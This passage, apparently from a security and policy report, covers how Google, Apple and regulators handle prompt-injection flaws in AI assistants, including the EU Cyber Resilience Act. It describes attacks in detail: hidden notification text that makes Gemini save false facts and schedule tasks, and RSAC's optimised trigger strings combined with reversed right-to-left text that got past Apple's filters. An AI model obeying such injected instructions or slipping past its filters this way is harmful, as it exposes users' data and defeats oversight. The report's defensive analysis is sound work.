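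He also got Gemini to save a false fact about the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task to read out recent messages, neither of which the calendar attack had achieved. The memory belongs to the user's account, so a message received on a phone could affect what Gemini does on the same person's computer or smart speaker. Gemini could also announce an invented message from a real contact. The attacker didn't need to know any of the victim's contacts, because the hidden text could make Gemini use a name from the other notifications. A confirmation step wouldn't prevent this, since the harm comes from what the user does after hearing the message.

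SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, 89 days later, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated it. SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) noted that SafeBreach listed no CVE number and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

SafeBreach published its findings 201 days after the fix. Google Project Zero's usual 30-day wait gives people time to install a fix, but nobody had to install this one. SafeBreach published to raise awareness and encourage stronger defences, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. It could have done that sooner. Other voice assistants might have the same problem if they treat their own output as proof of what the user heard, and their makers could have used the warning in December.

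### Closing a route without removing the weakness

The improved classifier stops the attack at its first step by catching the hostile notification. SafeBreach doesn't describe any change to the consent check. If Google left that check as it was, a message that gets past the classifier could exploit the same mismatch.

A stronger fix would have ordinary code, rather than the model, ask the user for confirmation. When the model issues a command to open a window, the code could speak a fixed sentence in the user's language, such as "Open the living room window?", and accept only a reply to that question. Zhang and colleagues recommended something similar for Android phone agents. Google may have made this change without announcing it.

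Even with that repair, Gemini could still mistake a stranger's message for an instruction. Google doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection, which Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

Google uses each report to improve its future defences. Staff reproduce the attack, check whether it duplicates an earlier one and add it to an internal catalogue. They then use AI to generate variations, train the classifiers on some of these and keep others back for testing. For urgent cases, Gavish describes "point fixes", such as blocking a particular text pattern or changing which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Google can make these by editing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. An attacker may only need to rephrase the message to get past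 a blocked text pattern, whereas a rule about tools can stop many differently worded attacks.

Google tests a defence by running simulated attacks against apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off. This is a sensible test, but it only measures protection against the attacks in Google's collection. After the calendar report, Google reran the researchers' prompts "along with numerous variations" and was satisfied with the results. Yair's second attack did more than vary the wording. It got through by fooling the check Google had added.

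Google's researchers tested attacks that learn about a defence and adjust to it. In 16 of 24 cases, these had a higher success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences than attacks that did not adapt, SecurityWeek reported in 2025. Google has trained later models against automated attacks of this kind. Gavish says this training has reduced the success rate, but gives no figures.

Nassi and colleagues were too optimistic about how hard a bypass would be. They considered a company that used five defences together, including keeping agents' data separate and asking for confirmation after the assistant reads outside content. They estimated that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, doctoral-level skill in AI, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. On their scale, the likelihood would fall from 2.5 to 1.17, which counts as unlikely, and no threat would remain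 above medium risk.

But the average of 1.17 is only just below the cut-off of 1.2. If the attacker needed one graphics server instead of a cluster, the average would rise to 1.33, and the most damaging attacks would be rated high risk again. Yair sent his second report 52 days after Google's June statement, and his account mentions neither special hardware nor inside knowledge. This doesn't refute the estimate, because Google's defences were not the same five and Yair knew Gemini unusually well. Still, it suggests companies should be wary of scoring a new defence by imagining what an attacker would need to beat it.

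Miggo's attack is weaker evidence about the latest defences because its sample text refers to Saturday 19 July, which suggests that Miggo tested it in mid-2025, before the November improvement. The attack shows that Google's earlier classifier could miss plausible wording, but not that anyone has got past the newer defences. Kaspersky expects new bypasses, which seems likely given the record so far.

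### What a server-side fix does well

When Google improves a classifier on its servers, the change can protect a Samsung phone as soon as it protects a Google Pixel. Samsung doesn't have to test or ship anything. The change also helps people who never install updates, and those whose phones no longer get them, as long as the phones can still run the assistant. By contrast, when Apple corrects an on-device model, it has to wait for customers to install a new version.

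A server-side fix also makes published details of a flaw less useful to attackers. With Gemini, attackers had no patch to study and no users were left on a vulnerable version, so publishing the notification attack after the fix was much less risky than publishing an equivalent flaw in Android itself would have been.

Fixing a flaw on the server saves time only in delivering the fix, not in developing it. Google took 89 days to mitigate the notification attack, longer than the 77 days Samsung needed for an ordinary flaw in its image codecs. A classifier needs examples, training and testing before it can go live, and if it is wrong, it could block harmless messages for a very large number of people. Google has faster options, such as switching off the affected tool for everyone until a better fix is ready. That would have annoyed people who have their messages read to them while driving, but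 it might be justified if attackers were already using the flaw.

In May 2026, Google acknowledged a bug that let someone holding a locked Android phone use Gemini to send texts without entering the PIN. Users were still waiting for a fix on 19 July, according to Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026).

### What outsiders can't check

An error in ordinary code in Google's Chrome browser let a malicious extension gain extra access through the Gemini panel. The researcher who found the flaw reported it nine days after Google confirmed the notification fix.

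| | Chrome's Gemini panel | Notification attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 23 November 2025 | 17 August 2025 |
| Fixed | Early January 2026 | By 14 November 2025 |
| Public identifier | CVE-2026-0628 | None listed |
| Published severity | 8.8 (high) | No CVSS score |
| How a user can tell they have the fix | Chrome 143.0.7499.192 or later | No version to check |

Chrome users can check whether they have the fix by comparing their browser's version number with the patched one. For the notification attack, they have to rely on Google's statement that it fixed the flaw, which SafeBreach made public more than six months later. Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, could report only that Google had made the fix on its side and that there was no specific update to install.

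When Gemini blocks suspicious content, Google notifies the user that a particular file or message looked dangerous and links to a general help page. This notice isn't an advisory, because it doesn't disclose that Gemini had a flaw. Someone whose assistant did something strange in October 2025 would have had no reason to connect it with their notifications until June 2026.

A better classifier stops new hostile messages, but it doesn't necessarily remove a false fact that Gemini has already saved or cancel a task that is already scheduled. Nobody is known to have used the attack, so there may be nothing to remove, but with an advisory, users would know to check their saved information and scheduled actions.

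Users can reduce their exposure by disconnecting the Utilities app in Gemini's settings or turning off the Google app's permission to read and reply to notifications. Kaspersky also suggests hiding message previews, so that notifications contain no message text for Gemini to read. These settings would have been most useful before 14 November, while the flaw was unpatched and unknown to the public. Google could have warned people then without revealing the technique, for example by advising them to be careful about having Gemini read messages from strangers. But even a vague warning might have led attackers to look at notifications.

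A device maker is in nearly the same position as its customers. Samsung's support staff, for example, may have to answer questions about an attack like this one. If SafeBreach gave Samsung the details, Samsung could try the attack on a test phone and see it fail. But without the old version of Gemini for comparison, it couldn't be sure it had set up the test properly. It also couldn't tell whether Google had changed the classifier, the model or the consent check.

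A valid test result can go out of date, because an old attack may start working again if Google replaces the main model, retrains the classifier, or loosens it in response to complaints about false alarms. Neither of these cases shows that this has happened to Gemini. But an outsider would have difficulty detecting it, so the lack of known examples isn't very reassuring.

Google is well placed to reduce this risk because its catalogue contains the old attacks and it already has a system for running them. Gavish doesn't say whether Google reruns the whole catalogue before every change to Gemini. Google could commit to doing so and publish a dated log of fixes, with a version label for the model and the classifiers. The log wouldn't need to reveal how any defence works. Google could also let the original finder retest the attack after major changes, and share the results with device makers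 such as Samsung. Publishing the labels would give attackers a small advantage, because they would know when to retry old attacks. But attackers can already retry them at any time by sending themselves a message, whereas device makers currently have no signal that they should repeat their tests.

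## Fixes that must be installed on the device

The model and its filters run on the customer's phone or computer, so Apple couldn't stop RSAC's attack by changing its own servers. RSAC reported the attack on 15 October 2025. According to RSAC, Apple's protections arrived in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, which Apple released 160 days later, on 24 March 2026. They protected only the people who installed the update. Google took 89 days to mitigate the notification attack on Gemini, and its users didn't have to install anything.

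### How RSAC got past Apple's filters

To get an iPhone app to show forbidden text, an attacker had to make the model abandon the app's task and follow their instruction, and also get the text past an input filter and an output filter.

RSAC solved the first problem with a Neural Exec, a technique that Dario Pasquini, then a researcher there, had developed with two colleagues. It puts one string of characters before an instruction and another after it. A computer optimises these strings until the model obeys any instruction placed between them. They look like gibberish to a person. The attacker can change the instruction without computing the strings again, and the strings still work when surrounded by text the attacker didn't write, such as the rest of a web page.

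The filters would still have caught an insult or a phishing message. So RSAC wrote the forbidden text backwards and added a Unicode character, intended for languages such as Arabic, that makes screens display text from right to left. The user could read the text as normal English because the filters checked only the meaningless reversed string. Security researchers have used this trick for years, and RSAC was surprised that it still worked.

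The model's output was still backwards, and it was readable only because the app applied the direction character when displaying it. An app that removed the character would have shown nonsense, so app developers could have blocked this version of the attack themselves if they had known about it.

In each of its 100 trials, RSAC randomly picked a task that an app might give the model (such as changing a text to American spelling), an offensive or harmful sentence that the researchers had written by hand, and a paragraph from a random Wikipedia article. RSAC hid the attack inside the Wikipedia text and sent the whole prompt to the model through the operating system. The attack succeeded 76 times, which suggests an average success rate between 67% and 83%.

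This was a decent test of whether an attacker can make the model write a chosen sentence, but it did not test whether an attacker can steal anything. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* warns that an attacker might have reached health data in SmartGym, a fitness app, or family videos in VLLO, a video editor, but it describes no trial against either app. An attacker would have to get hostile text into the app and get the data out, and strangers have few ways to put text into a fitness app that reads only its owner's workouts.

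### The estimate of exposed users

RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than a million people were already using apps that could expose them to the attack. It had no download figures, so it counted the App Store reviews of apps that Apple had named by September 2025 as using the on-device model, and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write a review. On that assumption, an app with 1,000 reviews has 20,000 to 200,000 downloads. RSAC then estimated how many of the downloads were recent enough to include the AI features.

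The tenfold range could come entirely from the assumed review rate. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out apps that Apple didn't name and apps that adopted the model later. Or it could be too high, because people delete apps, some customers have phones that can't run the model, and many apps never pass strangers' text to the model. RSAC called its calculations rough. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* repeats the range without the assumptions behind it.

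Even a million users would account for only about 0.5% of the 200 million or more devices that RSAC estimated could run Apple Intelligence in December 2025, and RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used the attack. These facts make the 160 days easier to defend, although Apple was encouraging developers to adopt the model throughout.

### What Apple changed and what it published

Apple had earlier opportunities to ship a fix. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3* (2026) dates that release to 11 February, 119 days after RSAC's report. Apple can also send small security fixes, called Background Security Improvements, between system releases. Nagoya University's *Security Information for macOS, iOS, iPadOS* (2026) notified the university's users of a batch of these on 18 March, six days before iOS 26.4 was released.

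A likely reason for the wait is that iOS 26.4 also replaced the on-device model. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* (2026) lists a new model that is better at following instructions and using tools, and guardrails changed to block harmless text less often. The original guardrails were strict, and MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts* reports that the model frequently refused prompts containing the names of Apple's own products.

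Apple relaxed its guardrails in the same release that, according to RSAC, hardened the system against this attack. The two changes are compatible, since a filter can be changed to recognise reversed text and to stop rejecting harmless words. But together they make it hard to tell whether Apple stopped the attack by changing a filter, training the model to resist it, or both.

The new model might have stopped the attack by accident. RSAC found its strings by optimisation, and strings that control one version of a model may fail on the next, even if the new version is no better at distinguishing instructions from data. An attacker could then optimise new strings. RSAC published no success rate for iOS 26.4. A convincing retest would need newly optimised strings as well as the old ones.

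Neither Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4 and iPadOS 26.4* (2026) nor its *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026) has an entry for the attack. Each ends with a long list of people whom Apple thanks for their help without describing what they found, and RSAC isn't on either list. Apple sometimes adds entries late, and it added several to both documents on 11 May, but none concerns this attack.

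Apple lists some flaws in its AI features. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5 and iPadOS 26.5* (2026) includes one (CVE-2026-28963) in Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what is on the screen or in front of the camera. Someone with physical access to the phone could use the feature to reach sensitive data while the owner was controlling the phone from a Mac. Apple removed the faulty code. The flaw was in ordinary code rather than in an AI model, so Apple's usual entry format suited it.

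Apple reviewed RSAC's article before it came out, so this was not the kind of secret fix that CISA warns against. But people who rely on Apple's notes won't learn that iOS 26.3 had this weakness. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches (almost) everything again. March 2026 edition* (2026) counted 85 vulnerabilities fixed across Apple's systems, presumably leaving out RSAC's attack because Apple's notes do. An employer deciding whether to make staff update their phones would have had one less reason to do so quickly.

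### Which parts can change, and how

When an iPhone app misbehaves, the fault may be in Apple's model or in another component, and these components reach the phone in different ways.

| Part | How a change reaches an iPhone | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's model | System update | Apple, then the phone's owner |
| Apple's filters | System update, as with iOS 26.4 | Apple, then the phone's owner |
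| Adapter (a small add-on that specialises the model for one task) | Download arranged by the app | App developer |
| The app's system prompt | New version in the App Store, or a download from the developer's server | App developer |
| Tools that the app gives the model | New version in the App Store | App developer |
| The app's access to photos, contacts and similar data | Phone settings | The phone's owner |
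| A model shipped inside the app | New version of the app, or a download that it arranges | App developer |

A system update is the slowest of these routes and requires the largest download. On Macs with Apple's own chips, the macOS 26.4 update was about 7.15 GB, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple has released macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026). It included more than 70 listed security fixes, support for new headphones and eight new emoji. Users couldn't install the protection against RSAC's attack by itself, even if they had a slow connection or didn't want the new features.

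Apple also patched older systems that day, including iOS 18, but apps on those systems had no access to the on-device model. The exposed users were those on iOS 26.0 to 26.3 or the matching versions of macOS, and their only fix was to update to 26.4, which included the new model.

It is unclear whether Apple could send a model or filter through Background Security Improvements, which it designed for small fixes to components such as Safari's web engine. A filter might be small enough, but a whole model probably isn't.

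Google separates the model from the operating system more. On Android, a system service called AICore runs Gemini Nano, Google's small on-device model, and keeps it up to date, so Google can replace the model without waiting for a phone maker to prepare a new version of Android. This should help most on phones whose makers are slow to release updates. But it also makes it harder to tell from the Android version which model a phone has, and therefore harder for a researcher to describe a flaw or for a developer to reproduce it.

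An iPhone app can check the system version to tell which of Apple's models it is using, but it can't keep an old model once the phone's owner updates the system. A developer who needs consistent behaviour can include an openly available model in the app, but then has to supply any security fixes for it.

### When a new model breaks an app

A new model can change an app's answers even where nothing was wrong with the old ones, so Apple told developers to test their prompts against the model in iOS 26.4. It told them to test again when it announced the model in iOS 27.

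Even an improvement to the model can break an app that uses it. Suppose a recipe app has always instructed the model to be brief, but the old model mostly didn't follow that instruction. A model that follows instructions better might shorten the recipe so much that it leaves out the oven temperature. Or suppose a notes app gives the model a tool for deleting notes, which the old model seldom used. If the new model uses tools more readily, the developer may need to add a confirmation step.

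Better instruction-following could also make prompt injection worse, because a model may become more likely to follow a stranger's hidden instructions unless it has been trained to ignore instructions in outside content. Apple doesn't claim in its list of changes that the newer models resist injection better.

Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* describes how to record each prompt's output from the old model, run the prompt on the new model and compare the results. If the difference matters, developers write a second prompt and have the app check the system version to choose between the two. They have to record the old model's outputs early, because Apple provides that model for comparison only as part of its beta programme.

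Apple listed the new model in its developer log in February, which gave developers some weeks to test it before its public release on 24 March. Apple's newsletter *Hello Developer* (2026) reminded them of the new model in March and announced a way to run the on-device model from Python on a Mac. This makes large tests much more practical, because a developer can run the same prompt several hundred times overnight.

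Apple's procedure covers output quality but doesn't mention attacks. An app that was safe with one model, perhaps because the model was too weak to follow a complicated hidden instruction, may not be safe with the next. Developers would benefit from keeping old prompt injections with their ordinary test prompts and rerunning both whenever the model changes.

After RSAC's report became public, a developer could also have used the version check to stop an app from reading web pages on any system older than 26.4, a use that Apple's instructions don't mention. This would have protected people who put off the system update but let their apps update automatically. But the developer would have needed to come across RSAC's article, because Apple's security notes gave no reason to restrict the app.

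How fast a developer can respond also depends on where the app keeps its prompt. If the prompt is part of the app, changing it requires a new release. Apple suggests that developers who want more flexibility keep prompts on a server, where the app can fetch the latest one each time it starts. Developers can then try a new prompt on a small group of people and reverse the change if it goes wrong. Apple also suggests saving a copy on the phone so the app still works offline.

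A developer who kept an app's prompt on a server could have added a new warning about hostile text and sent the revised prompt to most users' apps within a day. Such warnings are weak protection, and RSAC designed its attack to override them. A developer would do better to use the same connection to switch off a dangerous tool until Apple has a fix. The connection also adds a risk, because anyone who broke into the server could rewrite the app's instructions on every phone.

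### The Gemini lock-screen flaw

In July 2026, The Register, a technology news site, described a flaw in Gemini on Android 16 that did not depend on how the model responds to text. Gemini can send messages from a locked phone if the owner allows it. If the owner has disconnected Gemini from the messaging app, Gemini is supposed to ask for the phone's PIN first. Cluley (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone* that a particular multi-touch gesture let someone skip the PIN.

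Someone holding the phone could then send texts in the owner's name. They could also reconnect Gemini to other apps the owner had disconnected, such as WhatsApp, and the connection remained after the owner unlocked the phone. The attacker needed the phone in hand, so the flaw could not have affected millions of people at once, as a malicious message might. The danger comes more from a thief, a colleague or an abusive partner.

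A gesture that lets someone send a message without entering the PIN exploits an access-control error. The rule that sending a message requires the PIN is exact, and enforcing it doesn't require the model to interpret anything. Engineers can find and correct the point where the gesture bypasses the check, then write a test that repeats the gesture on every future version. Better still, they can put the check immediately before the message is sent, so that it applies however someone reached that step.

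Owners could also protect themselves before the fix. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* describes two settings, one that turns off Gemini on the lock screen and one that only stops it from making calls and sending messages there. Against RSAC's attack, owners could at best avoid apps that combined Apple's model with sensitive data, and most people don't know which apps those are.

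A conventional fix can still be slow. Gizchina puts the delay at roughly ten weeks because Google had apparently known about the bug since May. That date is uncertain, since Cluley says only that The Register had been receiving reports since May of ways around the lock screen. Cluley reported on 17 July that Google planned to release a fix that week, but Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) still described the fix as on the way on 23 July. It also reported Google's statement that the bug wasn't limited to Pixel phones.

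If the faulty check is in the Gemini app, Google can send a new version to every brand of phone through its app store. If it is in Android itself, Samsung and the other makers have to build the fix into their own updates. Gizchina expected the fix to arrive in a monthly Android security update. Either way, it might leave WhatsApp connected on a phone where an attacker had already reconnected it, so owners would still need to check their settings.

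Conventional fixes can be incomplete too. Privacy Guides describes another way around the lock screen, through Gemini's Deep Research feature. With a few minutes alone with the phone, an attacker could switch Google accounts, change security settings and copy the owner's conversations with Gemini. Google said it had patched this in 2024. The researcher who found it says the patch didn't cover the whole problem, and reproduced it in May 2026 on a fully updated Pixel 6a. Unlike a language model, though, a lock screen has a limited number of ways in, which engineers can in principle list and test.

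Apple fixed a similar flaw in Siri in iOS 26.4, the release with the protections against RSAC's attack. The flaw let someone with a locked iPhone view sensitive information through Siri, and Apple fixed it with "improved authentication". The notes list the flaw with a CVE number (CVE-2026-28856) and a credit to an anonymous researcher.

### Update periods for phones, speakers, glasses and cheap devices

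A fix that people have to install is only useful while the maker still supplies updates. Phones have the longest support. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (July 2026) still doesn't mention RSAC's attack, but it covers the iPhone 11. That phone launched in September 2019, so it was still getting security fixes almost seven years later. Google promises seven years of updates for phones from the Pixel 8 onwards, and Samsung promises the same for Galaxy S phones from the S24. Cheaper Android phones often get shorter support.

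These figures are weak evidence of how long makers will support AI models, though. The iPhone 11 can't run Apple Intelligence, which needs an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, so no iPhone with an on-device model is old enough to show how long Apple will maintain one. New models tend to need more memory, so a seven-year-old phone could still get repairs to its image decoder while its language model stays several versions behind, with whatever weaknesses it has. The makers could remove this doubt by stating whether their promises cover the model and its filters.

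The timing of releases adds to the delay. Apple released iOS 26.3 in February, 26.4 in March, 26.5 in May and 26.6 in July, at intervals of 41, 48 and 77 days, so a model fix that narrowly misses one release may have to wait six to eleven weeks for the next. Apple also issues small updates in between, such as iOS 26.4.2 on 22 April (*About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2*, 2026). But a new model needs more testing than a small repair, and developers need time with it too.

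People then have to install the update. In January 2025, about four months after releasing iOS 18, Apple reported that 76% of the iPhones introduced in the previous four years were running it. That is fast for consumer devices, but nearly a quarter of those phones still ran an older version. Such figures are a poor guide to how many people remained open to RSAC's attack because they combine all versions of a system. A vulnerable phone on iOS 26.2 counts as up to date, and a phone on iOS 18 counts as out of date even though it was never exposed.

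Smart speakers install updates automatically, so adoption is less of a problem as long as the speaker is plugged in and online. However, manufacturers promise updates for a shorter time. In 2021, Google promised at least five years of critical fixes for its Nest devices, counted from launch. Amazon promises security updates for Echo speakers for at least four years after it last sells the device as new. Amazon's promise can be better for late buyers, because someone who buys a Nest speaker three years after launch has only two guaranteed years left, while anyone who buys a new Echo gets at least four.

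A smart speaker's main language model usually runs on a server, so the company can repair it without updating the speaker. Software on the device still controls the microphone, wake-word detection and the connection to the server. If updates to that software stop, the microphone may be insecure even when the model is current.

Smart glasses can have more parts to update. Meta's glasses get their software through an app on the owner's phone, and much of the assistant runs on Meta's servers, so a fix might require a change to the glasses, the app, the phone's operating system or the servers. An owner told to "update the glasses" may update only one of these. Glasses also spend much of their time in a case with a flat battery, which delays installation.

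Low-cost devices vary most in how easily they can be fixed. When the model is on a server, as with FoloToy's bear, even a very cheap toy can get a new model or filter within minutes, faster than a thousand-dollar iPhone. But a small maker may have no way to update the chip inside the toy, or may stop paying for the server. Putting the model on the toy would remove the dependence on the server and keep what a child says from leaving the house, but parents would then have to install every later correction to the model, and they may not know that toys have updates.

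## Legal duties to report and to supply updates

From 11 December 2027, a company that puts a new connected toy on the EU market will have to handle the toy's security flaws for as long as people are likely to use it, normally at least five years. This duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, the Act has also required makers to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in their products.

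The Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network and that a company supplies commercially in the EU, even for free. The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name, regardless of who built the parts. An app that people install is also a product, so its developer has duties under the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a web application that people use only through a browser isn't a product unless it supports another product's functions. The Act therefore covers ChatGPT's phone app but mostly not the same chatbot in a browser.

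### What applies now and what starts in December 2027

| Duty | Start | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws and severe incidents; tell affected users | 11 September 2026 | All products within the Act's scope, including old ones |
| Assess risks, check outside components and report their flaws to whoever makes them | 11 December 2027 | Products placed on the market from that date |
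| Run a disclosure policy and publish details of fixed flaws | 11 December 2027 | The same |
| Supply free security updates for a stated period | 11 December 2027 | The same |

For hardware, "placed on the market" refers to each unit, not to the model range. A speaker designed in 2025 must therefore meet the full rules if the maker first supplies that unit in 2028. A toy bear placed on the market before Christmas 2026 has to meet only the reporting duties, unless its maker later modifies it substantially.

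EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, marks the Act as changed, but the current consolidated version has the same date as the original publication, 20 November 2024, which suggests a correction rather than a later amendment. The Commission adopted guidance on 27 July 2026 that changed no obligations or dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

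### Reporting an exploited flaw

A maker must report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting sets out three steps. Once the maker becomes aware of the exploitation, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due no later than 14 days after the maker has a corrective measure. The maker files all three on a single platform, which passes them to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform opened on 11 September, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

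Suppose a speaker manufacturer establishes at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026 that someone has been using hidden instructions to extract owners' messages. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, the manufacturer must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what it and its customers can do about them. If an improved content classifier goes live on 18 December, the final report is due by 1 January. Under the Act, a mitigating measure is enough to start the 14-day deadline, so the manufacturer can't delay the report by arguing that nobody knows how to repair the model completely.

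Under the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, a maker becomes "aware" when an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty". A customer's complaint or a news story doesn't start the reporting period, but the maker must look into it promptly. The platform doesn't record when a maker became aware, so makers need their own records, as cyberresilienceact.eu points out.

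Reliable evidence of a prompt injection may be hard to get. The hostile message can look like ordinary text, and the assistant's next action can look like something the owner wanted. If the model runs on the device, the maker may have no record of the exchange. If a toy calls another company's model, that company may have the most useful logs, and the Act doesn't require it to share them with the toymaker.

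Even if the reporting duties had been in force, they would not have applied to RSAC's attack on Apple's model or SafeBreach's attack on Gemini. Nobody is known to have used either attack maliciously, and a recital (one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles) exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. The duties would have applied to the flaws in Samsung's media library, because Meta told Samsung that attackers were already exploiting them.

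The maker must also inform affected users about an exploited flaw and anything they can do to limit the harm. This matters most for server-side fixes, because a company that discovers attackers using a prompt injection can no longer adjust a classifier without telling anyone. The company doesn't necessarily have to go public, since the European Commission's draft lets makers restrict the details to the customers concerned when wider disclosure would help attackers.

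Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the second notification. A severe incident is an attack on the maker's own development, production or maintenance that puts users at greater risk, such as inserting malicious code into an update. Rewriting an app's system prompt on the developer's server would probably count too, since every copy of the app would then follow the intruder's instructions.

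According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance adds that the reporting duty continues after a product's support ends, and that a maker must report an exploited flaw in another company's component only if attackers have exploited it in the maker's own product. The maker of an unsupported speaker may therefore have to report an attack on a flaw it no longer has to fix. If attackers exploited a flaw in a shared model through the assistant on Pixel phones, Samsung wouldn't have to report it until someone exploited it on a Galaxy phone.

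A prompt injection that leaks messages may also be a personal data breach under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The two laws have different reporting thresholds and recipients, as Addleshaw Goddard notes, so one attack can require two sets of reports.

The maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Read literally, the article on fines doesn't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what a company risks under the Act by failing to report before then. But the same reading would also postpone the Act's definitions, so a regulator might well resist it.

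The platform currently accepts only mandatory notifications. A later phase, which has no set date, will let researchers voluntarily report flaws that nobody has exploited, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Until then, someone who finds an injection flaw in a smart speaker has to report it to the maker or a coordinator.

### Whether an injection or a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't mention faulty code, and "susceptibility" fairly describes a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions. The Act takes the meaning of "cyber threat" from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose definition covers any potential action that could adversely affect information systems, their users or other people.

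An indirect prompt injection that sends out private messages or opens a door easily fits this definition. It also conflicts with the security requirements in the Act's first annex, under which products must protect data from unauthorised access and commands from manipulation that the user hasn't authorised. A calendar invitation that makes an assistant open the shutters is an example of such manipulation.

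Jailbreaks are harder to classify. If an adult gets a phone to write an obscene poem, the phone's data and functions are as secure as before. A jailbreak whose output harms somebody could be treated differently, because the broad definition of a cyber threat includes adverse effects on users and other people. But the Act's requirements are almost entirely about access, data, and whether functions remain available and uncorrupted, and it describes exploited vulnerabilities in terms of a malicious actor and a security breach. A regulator would probably conclude that most jailbreaks fall outside the Act, though neither the Act nor the draft guidance says so.

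The Kumma bear's answers about sex and matches would also be a weak case under the Cyber Resilience Act, because there was no attacker. The case would be stronger if a stranger used a prompt injection to control what the bear said to a child. General product safety rules cover many risks that the Act leaves out, and toys have their own safety law, so those are better places to look for a duty to correct the bear.

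Another provision requires products, subject to the maker's risk assessment, to reach the market without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". The industry knows that language models can follow hidden instructions, so a strict reading might rule out selling any assistant that reads email.

The European Commission's draft is more lenient. Under it, a flaw is exploitable only if an adversary could use it under practical conditions, and the maker decides from the risk assessment whether the product can go on sale securely. A general weakness in language models therefore probably doesn't count as exploitable, but a flaw that a researcher has exploited in a working attack on the product might. A private report or prominent press coverage can be enough to make a flaw known even if it has no CVE number, so a company can't avoid the rule by not assigning CVE numbers to its model-level flaws.

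Makers can't base the risk assessment on cost or their own appetite for risk, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains, and if no available measure deals with a risk adequately, they may have to change what the product does. For a speaker that opens the front door, this could mean requiring confirmation on a phone or removing the feature.

### A phone, a speaker and a toy

The Act treats an online service as part of the product if it meets three conditions, and calls such a service remote data processing. The service must process data at a distance, the product must lose one of its functions without it, and the maker must have designed and developed the software or had this done under its responsibility. A model on a server can meet all three conditions, but it fails the third if another company developed it outside the maker's responsibility.

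A model that runs on a phone isn't remote, so it is part of the phone, like the rest of the installed software. If the phone maker trained the model, as Apple did, there is no outside supplier. If another company supplied it, the model is presumably a third-party component. This is not certain, because the Act defines a component as hardware or software, and software as something that "consists of computer code". The draft guidance explains code as instructions that a computer runs directly or that someone writes in a programming language. A model's weights are numbers, which fit neither description well. A regulator would probably treat them as part of the software that runs them, since otherwise the Act would exempt the part of the phone that strangers can most easily manipulate.

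If a speaker uses a cloud model developed by its maker and can't answer questions without it, the model is remote data processing and legally part of the speaker. This is true even if the maker rents servers from another company, because the test is who developed the software, not who operates it. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* confirms this for the final guidance. The maker therefore has the same duties for a flaw in the cloud model as for one in the speaker's own software.

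Many speaker makers will fall in between. Under the draft, software counts as developed under the maker's responsibility only if a supplier builds it solely for that maker, to its specifications, and the maker owns the result. Licensing an existing service, or a slightly modified version of one, isn't enough. A speaker maker that pays a provider to adjust a standard model with a few thousand sample conversations has probably licensed a slightly modified version. It is unclear how much adjustment would make the model the speaker maker's own.

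When a toy calls a model that another company developed outside the toymaker's responsibility, the model is an outside service, because a recital of the Act excludes such cloud services. The model's provider has no duties under the Act for supplying it to the toymaker, although NIS 2, a separate EU directive on network security, may apply. The toymaker isn't excused, though. Under the European Commission's draft, manufacturers should treat such a service much like a third-party component, because it can compromise the product's security.

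The closest example in the draft is a banking app with a customer support chat that another company built and runs. An attacker might use the chat to impersonate the bank or send customers malicious content, so the bank has to isolate the chat from its main functions, control what data flows to it and check the content. A toymaker could do much the same by blocking the model's access to the toy's camera and filtering the model's answers. Any filter the toymaker develops and runs on its own server is probably remote data processing, so the toy may depend on two online services with different legal status.

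| | Phone, on-device model | Speaker, maker's cloud model | Toy, another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the model | Part of the phone; presumably a component if another company supplied it | Remote data processing, so part of the speaker | Outside service, treated much like a component |
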